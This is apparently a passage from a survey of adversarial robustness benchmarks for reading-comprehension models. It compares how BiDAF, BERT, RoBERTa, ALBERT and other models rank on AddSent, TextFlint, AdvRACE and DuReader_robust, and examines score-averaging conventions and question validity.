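Jia and Liang's transfer results show how much a ranking can depend on which model's weaknesses the test builder searched for. The table compares the single-model versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, which score 75.5 and 71.4 on ordinary questions.

| Added text | Match-LSTM's F1 | BiDAF's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent, random sentence | 39.0 | 45.7 |
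| AddSent, worst sentence for Match-LSTM | 27.3 | 40.3 |
| AddSent, worst sentence for BiDAF | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| AddAny, words that fool Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 57.1 |
| AddAny, words that fool BiDAF | 58.4 | 4.8 |

BiDAF leads by 13 points on the sentences that hurt Match-LSTM most and by less than 2 on those that hurt BiDAF most. With AddAny, the order reverses between the two rows, and either row alone would make one model look robust and the other useless.

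AddSent's official scores avoid this because each model is tested on the added sentence that most lowers its own score. BiDAF leads by 7.0 points on AddSent, almost the same as its 6.7-point lead on AddOneSent. Using a model to choose the sentences therefore does little harm to a comparison if the builder repeats the search for every model.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found the same problem while building AdvRACE, a set of altered multiple-choice questions. They searched for word replacements that made RoBERTa answer incorrectly, then tested three other models on the resulting text. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.7%, while XLNet's fell only from 79.9% to 74.7%, which put XLNet ahead. They left this alteration out of AdvRACE because they wanted a test that didn't depend on one model.

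#### Worst case or single case

BiDAF scores 45.7 on AddOneSent and 34.3 on AddSent, a gap of 11.4 points. It scores 40.3 on the sentences that lower Match-LSTM's score the most, so about half of the gap comes from sentences that are hard for both models. The other 6 points come from choosing the sentences that lower BiDAF's own score the most.

A test's name doesn't always show which kind of score it gives. Wang and Bansal recorded a model's worst result over several distractors in all their adversarial tests, including those with distractors at random positions. TextFlint's AddSentDiverse makes only one distractor per question, so its scores are not worst-case results.

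#### Which examples the average includes

Published F1 scores for BERT on AddSent range from 39.2 in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) to 65.7 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), which used BERT-base. This range is wider than the gap between BiDAF and BERT in any single paper's AddSent results. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports 51.0 for BERT-base, close to the 49.9 that Liu and colleagues measured and the 52.6 in *T3*.

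Differences in counting could explain nearly all of this. If the AddOneSent file holds 1,000 original questions and 787 altered ones, as its size suggests, the AddSent file would hold 1,000 original questions and 2,560 altered ones. Jia and Liang average one result per question, but someone could instead average over only the altered questions, or over every entry in the file.

Suppose BERT-base scores 88.4 on ordinary questions, as Liu and colleagues found. Its AddOneSent score of 63.4 in *QAInfomax* then implies a score *a* on the altered questions:

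$$0.787\,a + 0.213 \times 88.4 = 63.4$$

This gives about 57. The same steps give the other estimates below.

| Method of averaging | AddSent, estimated | AddSent, published | AddOneSent, estimated | AddOneSent, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result per question (*QAInfomax*) | starting point | 51.0 | starting point | 63.4 |
| Altered questions only (*Sub-part Alignment*) | 41 | 39.2 | 57 | 52.6 |
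| Every entry in the file (2023 paper) | 66 | 65.7 | 74 | 74.3 |

The match in the last row is very close, so the 2023 scores probably include all the original questions. The match for altered questions alone is looser, but differences between trained copies of BERT could account for the remaining gap. If this explanation is right, the same model can score 39, 51 or 66 on the same test with no change in its reading ability.

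*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports 89.1 on AddOneSent for DeBERTa-large. If that average includes the original, unaltered examples and the model scores about 94 on them, its score by Jia and Liang's method would be about 85. That would still be a loss of only 9 points, compared with 25 for BERT-base, so later pre-trained models became much harder to distract.

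#### How people checked validity

An invalid question lowers every model's score, and readers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened. For example, when Si and colleagues reworded the passages with a neural paraphraser, the accuracy of four models fell by 9 to 12 points. They then asked annotators to answer 50 of the altered questions, and the annotators marked 15 as unanswerable, 13 of them because the paraphrase had lost key information.

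Those 15 questions are more than enough to explain the drop. ALBERT, the best of the four models, answers 86.0% of the original questions. If it guessed among the four options on 30% of questions and did as well as before on the rest, its accuracy would be

$$0.7 \times 86.0 + 0.3 \times 25 = 67.7\%$$

ALBERT's actual accuracy was 73.7%, which is higher than invalid questions alone would predict, so the 12-point drop is not evidence that it is sensitive to wording. Si and colleagues also removed this alteration. TextFlint's PerturbAnswer lowers F1 by about 13 points on average, but there are no human answers to show how much of that drop comes from model errors rather than invalid questions.

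### Differences in what the models can do

Comparing TextFlint's tests with each other holds the method fixed. All its rules work independently of the model being tested, make one version of each question, and lack human answers. A reversal between two of these tests is therefore more likely to reflect the models.

DrQA and QANet have almost the same F1 on ordinary questions, 79.6 and 79.3. DrQA scores higher on AddSentDiverse, 40.6 to 22.1, but QANet scores higher on PerturbAnswer, 67.4 to 64.9. Accuracy on ordinary questions can't explain this reversal, and invalid distractors could explain it only if they happened to favor DrQA. DrQA seems to be better at rejecting a near-match and slightly worse at coping with new wording. Gui and colleagues tested only one copy of each model, so the 2.5-point difference could be chance, but the 18.5-point difference is too large for that.

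The ten models rank almost identically on PerturbAnswer and ModifyPos (rank correlation 0.99), but the correlation between AddSentDiverse and PerturbAnswer is 0.45. DrQA, for example, comes first on AddSentDiverse and eighth on PerturbAnswer. This pattern fits the distinction between overstability and oversensitivity, although ten models are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

### AdvRACE: four alterations and one ranking

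AdvRACE applies four alterations to the same 4,934 exam questions, each with four answer options. One builds two distractor sentences from the question and its wrong options and adds them at random places in the passage. For the 28.9% of questions in which the program finds no word to change, it inserts "not". TextFlint's AddSentDiverse lacks this safeguard. Another swaps neighbouring letters inside important words. The other two replace the wrong options, one with phrases that a model extracted from the passage and the other with options that a model wrote.

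The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Human scores are based on 50 questions per row, excluding the few that annotators judged invalid.

| Alteration | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Distractor sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| Swapped letters | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong options from the passage | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
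| Wrong options written by a model | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

The models rank in the same order on all four alterations as on the ordinary questions. ALBERT still ranks first even when the wrong options are phrases that another ALBERT model rated plausible.

The gaps between the models vary much more across the tests than their ranking does. ALBERT leads BERT by 17.5 points on ordinary questions, by 43.7 with distractor sentences and by 14.6 when a model writes the wrong options. With distractor sentences, BERT does no better than guessing. With wrong options written by a model, all four models lose between 17.6% and 19.0% of their accuracy, so this change makes the test harder without separating the models further.

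Alterations can rank models in the same order and still test different abilities. When Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on distractor sentences, its accuracy on them rose from 62.3% to 88.0% but fell by about 2 points on each of the other three alterations. But training on phrases from the passage raised accuracy on distractor sentences to 76.2%, perhaps because both alterations require a model to rely less on matching words.

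These training results are weak evidence about the model's abilities, because it may have learned a trick. Si and colleagues tested for this by adding the question and its correct answer to the passage, which should make the task easier. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8% on these passages. The copy trained on distractors scored 19.7%, below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it had apparently learned to reject any option that appeared beside the question.

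### DuReader_robust: agreement only about first place

Tang and colleagues tested three models on reworded questions, questions whose passages contain a misleading span, and questions about unfamiliar subjects from education and finance. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Chinese questions | BERT-base | ERNIE-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| Reworded | 69.3 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
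| With a misleading span | 38.4 | 38.3 | 47.0 |
| On unfamiliar subjects | 50.2 | 52.8 | 61.7 |

RoBERTa scores highest every time, though it is the only large model of the three. BERT and ERNIE are level on ordinary questions and misleading spans, but ERNIE leads by 4.6 points on reworded questions.

The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher when scores are close. By exact match, ERNIE overtakes RoBERTa on reworded questions, 58.1 to 55.2, and BERT overtakes ERNIE on unfamiliar subjects, 36.4 to 32.9. Whether one of these models is more robust than another therefore depends on both the alteration and the metric.

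Tang and colleagues kept many questions because ERNIE or RoBERTa had failed on them, but never used BERT to select questions this way. This should have favoured BERT, so ERNIE's lead on reworded questions and RoBERTa's lead on misleading spans are probably larger than measured.

The size of this bias is uncertain, because the tested models don't seem to be the copies used to select the questions. Half of the reworded questions had to change ERNIE's or RoBERTa's answer to be included, so the two models' shares of changed answers should add up to at least 50%, but the published shares, 19.9% and 16.4%, add up to only 36%. Testing retrained or different versions would explain the gap, since retrained copies of BERT also correctly answer some AdversarialQA questions that the original got wrong.

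People's scores suggest the set is mostly fair. Their average F1 drops from 89.8 on ordinary questions to 86.4 on a combined sample of the three harder kinds, while RoBERTa's drops from 84.2 to 62.8.

### What each score permits

| Test | Weakness it probes | Validity check | Conclusion that a score permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Accepting a near-match as the answer | Workers filter the sentences, and others answer the questions | How a model does against the worst of up to five near-matches |
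| AddOneSent | Accepting a near-match as the answer | Same as AddSent | Which model handles near-matches better, if the averages include the same examples |
| AddSentDiverse | Accepting a near-match just before the answer | No published human answers | Which model handles these distractors better, if the gap is large. The drop alone doesn't measure careless reading |
| PerturbAnswer | Failing on new wording around the answer | No published human answers | Which model copes better with the changes. Bad synonyms may cause much of the drop |
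| PerturbQuestion | Failing on a reworded question | No published human answers | Little about one model until people check the questions |
| ModifyPos | Relying on sentence order | No published human answers | Whether moving one sentence matters |
| AdversarialQA | Whatever weaknesses the workers found | At least one of three people must give the writer's answer | How far a model is from people on hard questions. Rankings are safest for models unlike the one in the loop |
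| AdvRACE | Distractors, swapped letters and tempting wrong options | Annotators answer 50 questions of each kind | How models compare on each alteration to multiple-choice questions |
| DuReader_robust | Rewording, misleading spans and unfamiliar subjects | Workers reject false paraphrases, and people answer a sample | How models compare on each kind of Chinese question, with some bias against ERNIE and RoBERTa |
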